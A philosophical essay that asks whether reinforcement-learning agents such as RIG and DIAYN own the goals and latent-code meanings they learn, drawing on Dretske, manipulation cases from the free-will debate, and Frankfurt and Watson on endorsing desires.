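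Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives an account of how meaning could affect what a system does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Dretske calls the fall in temperature the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is the past action of the person who connected the thermostat to the heating and not to the washing machine. The thermostat's inner state carries information about temperature, but the person who wired it put that information to use. The thermostat did not learn to use it, so any content the state has comes from that person's purposes.

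Learning can replace the person with the wire. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets, and states Dretske's conditions roughly as follows:

1. An inner state of the system varies with some feature of its surroundings. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state. The bird learns to peck.
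3. It learns this partly because the state varies with that feature. Pecking in that state pays off because there are pellets to eat.

The bird's own history has now given its state the job of indicating red pellets. If a red button later puts the bird in the same state and the bird pecks, the state has failed at this job by misrepresenting the button as food. According to Dretske, such a state has become a belief, and the pecking is an action governed by thought.

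### Codes, discriminators and labels

In the two-stage method of Péré and colleagues, a VAE first learns from images that the experimenters supply. Its codes vary with the ball's position, so they meet the first condition. At this stage, the codes control only the rebuilt image. If rebuilding the image counts as behaviour, the VAE also meets the other two conditions, because training strengthens the connections from code to image that use the information about the ball. If behaviour means movement, the codes control nothing yet and have no content of their own in Dretske's sense.

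The codes start to control movement once a policy learns to act on them, as in RIG. The arm learns to move one way when the code indicates that the puck is on the left and another way when the code indicates that it is on the right. It learns this because the code varies with the puck's position. This meets all three conditions, and would even if people had taken every picture the VAE learned from. Whoever gathers the images influences what the codes can indicate, but this does not determine whether their content is original or borrowed.

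When the arm gathers its own images, its history shapes the code's content in a second way. The arm's pushes on the puck create the variation that the code comes to indicate, and the code then guides further pushes. But retraining can change what a code indicates while the policy still responds to the old meaning. On Dretske's account, the policy would then be acting on a misrepresentation until it relearned its response.

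None of this applies directly to the goal code, because the program draws it at random, so it indicates nothing about the present scene. Its content comes from the encoder's use of the same codes. The code (0.3, 0.8) can stand for a place where the puck should be because the same code indicates that the puck is there when the encoder produces it.

A DIAYN label is also a random draw, but it has no second use of this kind. The discriminator has internal states that vary with the robot's position, and it learns to output "3" in response to some of them because they occur with label 3. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions about as well as any image classifier. The label doesn't meet them, because at the start of an attempt it doesn't correlate with anything in the surroundings. It later correlates with the robot being in the left room, but only because it caused the robot to go there. In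 this respect a label is more like an intention than a belief.

Dretske treats desires separately. According to Ludwig, a pure desire for some result is a tendency to form a link between an inner state and a movement when the movement brings that result. For a DIAYN agent the result is reward, which it earns by being recognisable. Taken literally, this means the agent desires to be recognisable and has learned to achieve this under label 3 by going left. If another skill also began to occupy the left room and training continued, the agent might well learn to go somewhere else under label 3. But if the discriminator is frozen, the agent earns reward under label 3 only in states that the discriminator assigns to that label, so going left is then the standard for success.

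So the structuring cause of the robot's left turn is a history of moves and rewards, and no person connected label 3 to that room. This is a good reason to deny that the content is borrowed in the way a thermostat's is. But it applies better to the particular content, going left, than to the general aim of being recognisable, which Eysenbach and colleagues wrote into the reward.

### Rewards that someone else chose

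Dretske's conditions require that learning make the connection, but they don't require learners to choose their own rewards. Choosing a machine's reward is therefore not the same as wiring its responses. The bird's tastes came from evolution, and a dog that learns to sit when it smells explosives works for treats that a trainer selected. The trainer also decided what the dog should look for, but the dog's response still depends on what the smell has indicated in its own experience.

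Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, since evolution or design can establish the same links between circumstances, inner states and behaviour. Butlin answers that without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He adds that one might require agents to be autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense, meaning partly independent of what their designers knew, but concedes that a full defence of the learning requirement needs more.

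The argument from what designers knew works for what each DIAYN skill turns out to be, because nobody knew that label 3 would mean the left room. It works less well for the kind of difference there can be between skills, because a designer can settle that in advance by restricting what the discriminator sees.

The designer's ignorance of what a label will come to mean also seems a strange reason to call that meaning the agent's own. A designer could run the training in a simulator, note what label 3 comes to mean, and then repeat the run with the same random numbers. The meaning would surprise the designer in the first run and be predictable in the second, although the agent would learn in the same way both times. It would be odd if the meaning were the agent's own only in the first run.

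*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) supports this point. It replies to Dretske's *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). According to Butlin, Dretske argues that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. The reply distinguishes a system that acquires a new representational state from one in which an existing state becomes representational. Designers could install states in advance that are "destined" to acquire predictable content and to govern behaviour through it. DIAYN's labels come close to this description. Eysenbach and colleagues installed them without content and they acquired it through training, although nobody could predict what content each label would acquire.

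A learned state may still serve the designer's purposes, as RIG's practice goals and DIAYN's skills both do. Butlin points out that forms of learning have functions, which come from natural selection or from the people who design them. But a guide dog's perception of a kerb isn't merely ours, even though the dog serves a purpose that people gave it. Showing that a state's content is original is therefore a fairly modest result, which leaves open whether the person who chose the reward is responsible for what the agent learned, the question behind philosophers' examples of manipulated people.

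### Whether content comes too cheaply

Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, develops patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, it learns to answer "panda" when the patterns occur. By Dretske's conditions AlexNet would therefore be an agent, although it pursues no goal. Its having a function is not enough to make it an agent, since hearts also have a function and are not agents.

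Butlin therefore adds that the learning process must be sensitive to *instrumental value*. The system must learn to produce an output because of what it makes possible later, such as a move that earns nothing now but leads to a place with much larger rewards. AlexNet can't learn this, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

Butlin does not discuss unsupervised learning, but the test is easy to apply to it. A VAE fails for the same reason as AlexNet, because the image it rebuilds does not change the next image it receives. DIAYN's discriminator also fails on its own. The policies of RIG and DIAYN pass. DIAYN's skills, for example, learned to cross a hallway that gave little reward because the room beyond it gave more. It is unclear whether the simulated arm of Péré and colleagues passes. Each whole movement is a single choice, scored by the ball's final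 position. This is much like the "bandit" problems that Butlin excludes, in which a system learns which option gives the most reward but its choices never change its situation.

If Butlin is right, a latent code becomes a goal when a policy that has learned through the consequences of its actions uses it as a target, not merely when a network learns it. Butlin intends this as a minimal notion, and warns that it doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

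Correlations that could serve as content are also easy to find. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, writes that mappings between inner states and things in the world "are cheap". In the images of Péré and colleagues, a code that correlates with a ball on the left correlates equally well with a patch of colour on the left. If an experimenter later showed the network a painted disc, it is unclear whether the code would wrongly indicate a ball or correctly indicate a patch of colour. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to establish that the states could misrepresent at all.

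Training on the consequences of action helps to some extent. If an arm can push balls but not painted discs, a policy that treats them alike will lose reward, which is a reason to say the code should have distinguished them. But a reward based on the distance between codes gives no such reason when both have the same code. RIG would record success as soon as the code matched the goal, whatever objects were on the table. Its encoder both describes the scene and determines the score, so the reward cannot reveal an error in the description.

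### Whether the content explains anything

Ludwig raises a different objection, that on Dretske's account a state acquires its content too late for that content to explain behaviour. The bird's state acquires the job of indicating pellets only once it already causes pecking. The bird pecks because the state was correlated with pellets during training, and the fact that the state now *means* pellets adds nothing to the explanation. The same is true of label 3, under which the robot goes left because doing so used to earn reward. Ludwig considers the reply that content may still point us to this history, and asks why we should not simply mention the history. Beckermann goes further and denies that having a meaning can be a cause even in people.

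The objection is convincing against Dretske's theory of causes, but it does less to weaken the claim that the content is the agent's own. That claim requires the content to come from the agent's learning, whether or not the content is also a further cause. The objection does mean that we should not picture the robot as reading a 3, understanding it, and then turning left.

Ludwig also argues that beliefs have no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may hit you, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Dretske's example of learning links one state to one movement, and Ludwig doubts that it can be coherently extended so that what a state causes depends on other states. Goal-conditioned policies are a partial answer, because they show that learning by reward need not tie each state to one movement. In RIG, the code for a puck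 on the left leads to a push if the goal is on the right, and to no push if the puck is already where it should be. One network learns from rewards how to respond to the code and the goal together, though this is still very far from the way a person's beliefs and desires interact.

Ludwig also imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by citing reasons, although there is no past learning. Engineers produce something similar whenever they copy a trained network into a new robot, which behaves like the old one from the start without having learned anything itself.

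Butlin accepts that an exact replica of a person that formed by chance would not at first be an agent. A copied network is a less extreme case, because learning was still part of the process that produced its behaviour. Butlin does exclude a network trained by supervised learning to imitate an agent's outputs, because that training ignores the outputs' consequences. By this reasoning, a robot with copied weights can have goals but a robot trained as a mimic cannot, even if they move identically. But if the content of label 3 came from another machine's experience, it is harder to call that content the new robot's own.

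### When the goal decides what counts as a state

RIG first learns to describe scenes and then picks goals from among the descriptions. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question this order, which they trace to the philosophical separation of facts from values. They observe that in most reinforcement learning, a designer specifies both the description of states and the reward in advance. They propose that in people and animals the two arise together, because a goal determines which differences between experiences matter. They take the idea partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that we group different objects as cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking, even if they have nothing else in common.

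Their main example is a walk to a park by one of six routes. If you only want to get there, all six are equivalent and form a single state. If you also want coffee on the way, they form two states, the routes that pass the café and those that do not. Formally, a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions belong to the same *telic state* if the ordering ranks them equally:

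A ~ B if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A.

Amir and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers and cares only about its expected number of wins. If the left lever wins 80 per cent of the time and the right lever 30 per cent, an agent that always pulls left expects 8 wins in ten tries and one that chooses evenly expects 5.5, so they are in different telic states. If both levers won equally often, every way of choosing would belong to the same state, and the agent would no longer distinguish left from right in its description of its world.

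DIAYN comes closer to this picture than RIG does. Its discriminator groups together states that count equally towards a skill, and these groups change as the skills do, so the description and the goal develop together. In RIG the description mostly shapes the goal, although the goals the agent pursues affect the images on which the encoder later trains. If Amir and colleagues are right about people, this favours the jointly trained agent, because its distinctions reflect what it is learning to do and not only what reduces the error in a reconstructed image. Their evidence for people and animals is suggestive, though. They cite findings that maps in the brain change with an animal's goals, but present their specific predictions about the brain as speculative.

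The theory is less helpful in explaining where the first goal comes from. Amir and colleagues point out that if goals determine what an agent values, using those values to choose its goals would be circular, and adding preferences about preferences only postpones the problem. They suggest judging a goal by the description of the world it produces, and they consider a description good if the agent can reach all of its states through a series of limited changes to its policy.

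Their algorithm starts with a goal and looks for states that the agent can't reach. When it finds one, it inserts an intermediate state and ranks it between the agent's present state and the distant one. The revised goal therefore reflects the agent's own abilities, and an agent with a different starting policy could end up with different intermediate states. But the distant state still ranks above the new one, so the algorithm adds intermediate steps towards what the agent already preferred. Somebody has to supply that first preference, the limit on each change and the rule for adding steps.

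## Does choosing the objective make the designer the author of what is learned?

Every agent described so far pursues an objective that people wrote before training began. This may seem enough to make those people the authors of whatever the agent learns. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The designer fixes the objective.
2. The objective and the environment together fix what the agent learns.
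3. Whoever fixes a result is its author.
4. So the designer is the author of what the agent learns.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the designer also fixed the environment. People who write both a simulated ant's objective and its simulator have done that. Nair and colleagues chose the table and the puck for their physical robot arm, but they didn't choose how pucks slide.

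### Specifying a result, foreseeing it and leaving it open

The objective and the environment also don't fully determine what is learned. DIAYN gives the same score to every way of matching labels to behaviours, and training settles on one from a random start. We could repair the second premise by adding the initial weights and every random number to the list of things the designer fixes, since a simulated training run can then be made repeatable. But the premise would then mean only that the result depends on a long list of inputs, most of which the designer never looked at.

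The premise that whoever fixes a result is its author is even weaker. Suppose a mathematician offers a prize for finding the smallest prime above some enormous number. The mathematician fixed the answer by choosing the question, since only one number qualifies, but the prize goes to the person who finds it.

Designers can be related to a result in at least three ways. Someone who rewards a robot for putting a ball in the left corner has specified the result. METRA's designers could foresee that an ant would travel, but did not specify its gait. DIAYN's designers set up a process and could not predict which behavior label 3 would come to stand for. Foresight matters because a person who foresees a result and starts the process anyway has in a sense chosen it. Foresight alone does not make anyone an author, since a forecaster who predicts rain has no part in causing it.

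A designer can even specify a result without mentioning it in the objective. Suppose DIAYN discovers the same 50 behaviours in every run, including a backflip, and assigns them to labels at random. Label 3 will produce the backflip in about one run in 50. A designer who repeats the training until this happens, and discards the other runs, has specified which behaviour label 3 produces without changing the objective or how the agent learns in any run.

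The designer's part in a result can therefore grow while the agent's part stays the same, so showing that the designer is an author does not show that the agent isn't one. Ruling out the agent would take a further argument that being designed by somebody else prevents an agent from owning what it does.

### Diana's zygote and Professor Plum

Philosophers discuss a similar argument in the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and morally responsible even in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Their opponents try to refute them with stories about manipulation.

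*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells a story by Alfred Mele in which a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about. Many people judge that Ernie is not responsible for this action. But he doesn't seem to differ in any relevant way from somebody who grew from an ordinary zygote in the same universe. If he is not responsible and there is no relevant difference, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

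Derk Pereboom argues for the same conclusion with four cases in which Professor Plum murders White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning strongly egoistic just before he decides. In the second, they program him long in advance, and he then lives a seemingly normal life until the murder. In the third, his upbringing indoctrinates him. In the fourth, he has a normal childhood in a deterministic universe, and nobody manipulates him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains that Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the last. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that in all four cases his act has its source in conditions beyond his control.

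An agent with a designed objective most resembles Ernie, or the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed in advance, because the designer's work comes before anything the agent does. But Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the conditions compatibilists usually set, such as responding to reasons, and RIG's arm meets few if any of them. The stories therefore cannot show that the arm is an author, though they can help with the narrower question of whether a designed objective would prevent an otherwise qualified agent from being one.

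### Accepting that a designed agent can own its acts

Some compatibilists accept that Ernie is responsible, which philosophers call the *hard-line* reply. John Martin Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011), considers parents who conceive a child intending him to perform a certain act 30 years later. Fischer argues that if we have good general reasons to be compatibilists, the parents' intention is irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible. Harry Frankfurt goes further, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and holds that even if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would still be responsible for what the character leads to. For Frankfurt, responsibility depends on how a person's desires fit together when the person acts, however those desires arose.

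If this is right, a designed objective neither prevents authorship nor contributes to it. Authorship would depend on what the agent is like now. Two robots with identical weights would have the same standing as authors, even if one had trained for weeks and the other had received a copy of its weights. Dretske's account of content, by contrast, treats the two robots differently.

A story without a manipulator gives this reply some support. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a very kind woman whose values change overnight because of an electromagnetic storm. She then kills her neighbour. If she is not responsible, it cannot be because somebody intended the murder. Similarly, a memory fault might flip the sign of one term in a robot's reward before training. Nobody would have chosen the resulting objective, but the robot would be no more the author of what it learned than if somebody had. So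 the presence of a designer does not seem to be what keeps an agent from being an author. Pereboom could agree, and conclude that neither the robot with the fault nor the one with a chosen objective is an author.

Michael McKenna, another defender of the hard line, takes Pereboom's four cases in reverse order. He begins with the ordinary Plum, argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether he is responsible, and concludes that we should be undecided about the manipulated Plum too. This strategy is harder to use for machines because it starts from an ordinary agent that nobody designed, and every learning machine we know of has a designer. Evolution determined much of what people find rewarding, and we do not usually call it the author of their plans. But people can question what they find rewarding, so the comparison supports the hard line only for agents that can do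 the same.

McKenna has also suggested that people manipulated in mid-life are fully responsible for what they do afterwards but responsible for fewer things, since they are not responsible for the character they act from. Similarly, a more capable DIAYN agent might own its skill of going left under label 3 without owning the general aim of being recognisable.

### Pointing to a difference in history

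Other compatibilists give a *soft-line* reply. They agree that some manipulated people are not responsible, but deny that ordinary people are in the same position. Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that this commits them to some plausible condition on responsibility that the manipulated person fails to meet.

The condition may concern the person's ability to assess values. Mele contrasts Chuck, who deliberately made himself wholehearted about cruelty, with Sally, a gentle woman who wakes up with Chuck's values because psychologists implanted them while she slept. Both then kill someone. Chuck helped form his values, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's judgement completely.

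If bypassing is the problem, an objective that designers install before training does no harm, because the agent has no capacities yet for them to bypass. De Marco and Cyr point out that, for the same reason, this condition cannot distinguish Ernie from anyone else. Replacing an objective later would matter more only if the agent could assess its values. A half-trained ant cannot, so a developer who switched it from DIAYN's objective to METRA's would still bypass nothing.

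Alternatively, the difference may be whether the manipulator intended the particular act. Diana made Ernie to bring about one event. DIAYN's designers wanted recognisable skills but didn't plan which skill label 3 would produce, so on this view their choice counts against the agent's ownership of the general aim but not of the particular skill. A designer who repeats the training until label 3 produces a backflip is much closer to Diana.

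Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that manipulation arguments need a manipulator who can predict perfectly what the victim will do, and that even in a deterministic universe someone like Diana could not. The designer of a simulated agent can predict its behavior perfectly by repeating a run exactly. This doesn't work for a physical robot, because no two of its runs begin in the same conditions.

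However, unpredictability does little to make the agent the author of what it learns. Philosophers have varied the stories so that the manipulated person has a small chance of falling unconscious instead of acting. Nothing then determines the act, but most people still judge the case the same way. Likewise, adding random numbers to training makes the result harder for a designer to predict but doesn't give the agent a larger part in producing it.

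Critics of soft-line replies can invent a manipulator who supplies whatever history a reply requires. Engineers can actually supply such a history. If authorship required an agent to gather its own experience, they could program it to do so, as RIG's designers did. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer still favours a positive condition, under which responsibility requires the right kind of history and not just the absence of a bad one. An agent that had shaped its goals through its own attempts might meet such a condition, while a robot with a copied network would not.

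### When training also produces the objective

The designer does not always write the reward that an agent learns from. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this reward, r, from fitness, F, which is the experimenters' measure of success over an agent's whole life. They search for the reward function

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)],

where h is the history of an agent that learns with reward r in a randomly drawn environment. In other words, they try each reward function on many new agents and keep the one whose agents do best.

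In their first experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, there is no food during the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it does then can raise its fitness directly. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one usually gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 in the step after it opened a box. This difference led agents to play with empty boxes, so they had already learned how to reach and open them when the food appeared.

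The second experiment has three corridors with a worm at the end of one of them, which the agent cannot see until it gets there. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The reward is

r = β_F × (1 after a meal, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term therefore favours actions that it has neglected.

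| Reward | β_F | β_c | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best weights, an action the agent last took ten steps ago earns a reward of 0.89, about six times what a meal adds. When only eating earned a reward, the agent usually got stuck, because its model of the world kept predicting worms where it had found them before. Although nobody chose the winning weights, Singh and colleagues chose the two terms, and they included the one for neglected actions because they expected exploration to help.

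Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a network to compute the reward from everything that has happened in the agent's life so far. The agent adjusts its policy to earn this reward, and an outer loop adjusts the network so that agents collect more of the task's own reward over their lives. In one task, a goal stayed hidden in the same place for all 200 episodes of a life. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, then to reward returning to it. In another, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, so the agent was less committed to the previously better object when the values changed.

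The learned reward also helped agents whose controls were reversed and agents that used a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reward captures what an agent should do, while a policy captures how to do it. But each new agent began with random weights and received a finished reward network shaped by other agents' experience. It did not learn the reward, which was as much a given for it as one written by an engineer.

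In other work, the rule by which agents learn is itself learned. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) set out to derive such rules from data, and *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) found one that outperforms the rules people had designed. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a version called Disco57 averaged 13.86 over the middle half of its scores on a benchmark of Atari games. It also worked on three benchmarks that weren't used to discover it. Another version, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did better still. Part of the rule concerns predictions whose meaning nobody defined in advance, and Oh and colleagues found that these predictions pick out coming events such as large rewards,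 or changes in how random the agent's behaviour will be.

In all this work, the standard for judging what is learned stays fixed, whether it is the number of meals, the task's reward or the score in a game. Researchers could have a system learn that standard too, but they would need another standard to decide which version is better. A defender of the original argument can therefore always point to a designer who chose the highest standard.

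If this defence rules out the agent as an author because a fixed standard came from outside, it also rules out the designer, who did not choose everything that made them want a robot of this kind. Pereboom accepts a similar conclusion about everybody's actions. Anyone who still counts the designer as an author cannot use the regress only against the agent.

### Whether distance weakens the designer's part

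A learned reward is further removed from the designer's choice than a written one, but how much this matters depends on how closely the result follows the choice. Suppose Singh and colleagues had counted sips of water at the ends of the corridors instead of worms. The best reward would presumably have put the same heavy weight on neglected actions, because exploration helps the agent find anything hidden there, and only the smaller weight would have moved from eating to drinking. The agent values worms because the experimenters chose to count them, but it explores mainly because of the corridors and because it can't see ahead. The experimenters built the corridors too, but if the agent had been outdoors, no one would have designed the terrain.

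In other cases, distance only makes the designer's part harder to see. The outer loop used by Zheng and colleagues made agents curious because curiosity raised the score on the experimenters' tasks, but someone who watched the agents search empty rooms might think their curiosity had no outside cause. A designer could also repeat the whole search several times and keep the reward function whose agents behaved as the designer had hoped. That would specify the result as surely as waiting for the backflip, and would leave even less sign of it in the code.

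### One goal space or a succession of them

An agent might have a better claim to authorship if it produced new goal spaces and not just new goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction. It calls a process open-ended for a given observer if, at every moment, the process will still go on to produce something the observer considers new. In a *first-order* problem, all goals come from a single goal space, while in a *second-order* problem, one open-ended process generates goal spaces and another generates goals within each.

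Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that first-order novelty can be trivial. A robot can set itself new target speeds forever (1 metre per second, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on) without ever reaching 2.

RIG is first-order, since it draws all its goals from one latent space, which supplies new goals much as the scale of speeds does. Retraining complicates this classification, because each retrained VAE gives the codes slightly different meanings, so the results could be called a succession of goal spaces. But the camera, the number of coordinates and the objective stay the same, and the codes' meanings will probably stop changing once the arm has seen everything it can reach. DIAYN is also first-order. With 50 labels, it is not open-ended in the long run, although the labels can keep acquiring new meanings until training settles. HOLMES comes closer to being second-order, since it adds new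 VAEs as its discoveries accumulate.

Generating new goal spaces would not be enough for authorship, though. An engineer could write a program that adds another randomly chosen image feature to an agent's goals every day. The program would keep producing new goal spaces, but nothing in the agent's experience would affect the rule it followed. Novelty also depends on what the observer has seen before, which has no bearing on whether I am the author of a plan.

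### Where the agent ends

Sigaud and colleagues call an agent autotelic if the process that generates its goals is "fully internal to the agent". To apply this definition, we have to know what belongs to the agent. The game-playing program Agent57 has a mechanism that sets how much weight exploration gets relative to score. Its developers described this mechanism as independent of the agent, but Colas and colleagues had to count it as part of the agent to call Agent57 autotelic. Colas and colleagues note that many other systems with external goals can be converted into autotelic ones in the same way.

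Redrawing the agent's boundary does not change the program, so authorship cannot depend on where the boundary lies unless there is an independent reason to draw it in one place. Without such a reason, we could count the developers as part of the agent, and every agent would then choose its own objective.

Drawing the agent's boundary narrowly has equally odd results. Singh and colleagues observe that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, although the usual diagrams of reinforcement learning put the source of reward in the environment. They therefore divide the environment into an external part and an internal part that produces the rewards. The "agent" is then only the part that makes decisions, so an animal's hunger lies outside the agent.

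Asking what affects the choice of goals is more informative. DIAYN draws each label with the same probability whatever the robot has done. RIG fits its goal distribution to images that include some from the arm's own practice, so earlier attempts affect which goals come next. This difference remains wherever we draw the boundary.

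## Must an author be able to assess and revise its goals?

A RIG agent's past attempts affect which goals it sets next, but the agent never judges whether those goals are worth pursuing. On one long-standing view, such judgement is part of what makes a goal somebody's own. If two people get the same ambition from their parents, the one who has thought it over and kept it seems more its author than the one who has never considered it.

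### Choosing the route and choosing the destination

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls engineers' notion of autonomy "oddly weak". Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous if it copes with traffic without human help, even though they gave it the goal of driving safely and efficiently to wherever its user wants to go. In philosophy, autonomy usually means the ability to "give oneself the law", as Kant put it. An agent with this ability might decide by itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

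Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, describes a scheme by Margaret Boden in which autonomy comes in degrees. An agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms organise themselves instead of following an imposed plan, and the more the agent can reflect on them and change them. RIG, Skew-Fit and DIAYN all learn from experience. DIAYN may also have a little self-organisation, because its skills emerge as the policy and the discriminator adapt to each other, although a central training program adjusts both. None of these agents can reflect on its mechanisms. Wheeler thinks even Boden's scheme requires too little, because a fully autonomous agent must also form its own plan of life and revise it in the light of evidence.

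### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; collected in *Free Will*, Watson, 1982) gives an influential account of how people make a desire their own. People have desires about their desires. Someone who wants to concentrate on work may also want that desire to prevail over the others. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Curiosity about a desire is not enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug.

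Frankfurt imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The first hates the addiction and wants the desire to abstain to win, so when the craving wins, this addict can say that an alien force was at work. The second is delighted to be addicted and would restore the craving if it faded. The third has no preference about which desire wins. Frankfurt calls this addict a *wanton*, his word for any creature without second-order volitions, including all animals and very young children. A wanton may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but never considers whether to want it.

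The willing addict could not have stopped wanting the drug, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely because he has made the craving his own. If so, an author need not have invented its goals or been able to have different ones. Frankfurt adds that if somebody else had deliberately caused the addiction, that person and the addict could both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who turn on the same light at the same moment with separate switches. In the same way, a designer and a robot could both be fully responsible for what the robot does.

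The robots described so far are at best wantons. DADS predicts where its skills lead and picks the sequence with the highest expected reward. This is a kind of reasoning about means, but no part of the program assesses whether the reward is worth pursuing.

It would be easy to give an agent the outward form of a second-order volition, but that form isn't enough for endorsement. The modular arm of Laversanne-Finot and colleagues already computes an interest score for each module and uses these scores to determine which goals to practise. One could describe the scores as a preference about which goals should move the arm. If such a preference were enough for endorsement, every agent with a rule for choosing among its goals would endorse them.

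### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that Frankfurt's account doesn't explain why second-order volitions have any authority. They are only desires, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. A person could also be a wanton about second-order volitions, not caring which of them wins. Frankfurt had foreseen an endless series of higher desires, and replied that a person can end it with a commitment so decisive that no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary because it doesn't explain what makes the commitment the person's own.

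The objection applies directly to machines. Suppose engineers gave the arm a second number that rated its measure of interest, and a third that rated the second. The training program would compute more, but we would have no more reason to treat the third number as the arm's judgement than as another of the engineers' settings.

Watson instead distinguishes valuing from wanting. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends they would defend, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good life. According to Watson, people act freely when these values determine what moves them. They usually first ask which course of action is worth taking, and any preference about their own desires follows from the answer.

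Values have authority because they make up the standpoint from which a person judges everything else. We can reject some values only by relying on others, and anyone who rejected them all would have no standpoint left to judge from. This also makes the regress of standards for learned objectives less worrying. An agent need not have chosen every standard it uses, but it needs enough of them to use some in judging others.

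DIAYN's objective rewards both recognisable skills and random actions, which can conflict. Its designers fixed the relative weight of the randomness at 0.1, so training settles every conflict by adding the two weighted rewards. The agent never treats one reward as evidence that the other is a mistake.

Watson's account is incomplete as well. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson notes that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their lives, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. He admits that indoctrination is equally a problem for his own account, because a state can implant values as well as desires. The ability to assess goals is therefore probably not enough for authorship, and it also matters where the standards came from.

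### Updating a goal and revising it

Agents trained with RIG, Skew-Fit or DIAYN *update* their goals, meaning that they apply a fixed standard to new information. They do not *revise* their goals, which would require changing a goal or a standard because they had found something wrong with it.

| Method | What changes during training | The standard that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| RIG | The latent codes and the bell curve that supplies goals | Rebuild images accurately and bring the current code close to the goal code |
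| Skew-Fit | The same codes, and how often each kind of image serves as a goal | Weight images by their density raised to the power α |
| DIAYN | Which behaviour each label produces | Make the label easy to guess while acting randomly |

RIG's reward formula is in the training program, and nothing in the policy represents it. The closest thing to a representation is the network Q, whose estimates of future reward depend on the objective, but Q cannot represent a different objective or compare the two. Skew-Fit would keep using a value of α even if that value defeated the method's purpose, as −2.5 does in the example with three places. DIAYN's discriminator predicts which label a state belongs to, but it cannot assess whether being recognisable is worthwhile.

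Updating can still change a goal a lot, as when label 3 comes to mean the middle room after somebody locks the left one.

An agent that follows a fixed rule can still revise its goals if the rule lets what the agent discovers count as a reason against the objective itself. A court can strike down a statute while following fixed rules of procedure, and human brains presumably follow fixed laws too. So the fact that a computer always follows some fixed rule does not show that it can only update its goals and never revise them.

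For an agent to revise its objective, designers would have to add a mechanism that represents that objective and at least one alternative in a form the agent can reason about. The agent could not compare them fairly by using its present objective as the measure. For example, if that objective rewards only the number of skills the agent can tell apart, a simulated ant that identifies each skill perfectly would score higher for holding 50 recognisable poses than for walking in eight recognisable directions.

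| Standard | 50 poses | 8 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in natural logarithms | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Distance travelled, in metres | 0 | 10 |

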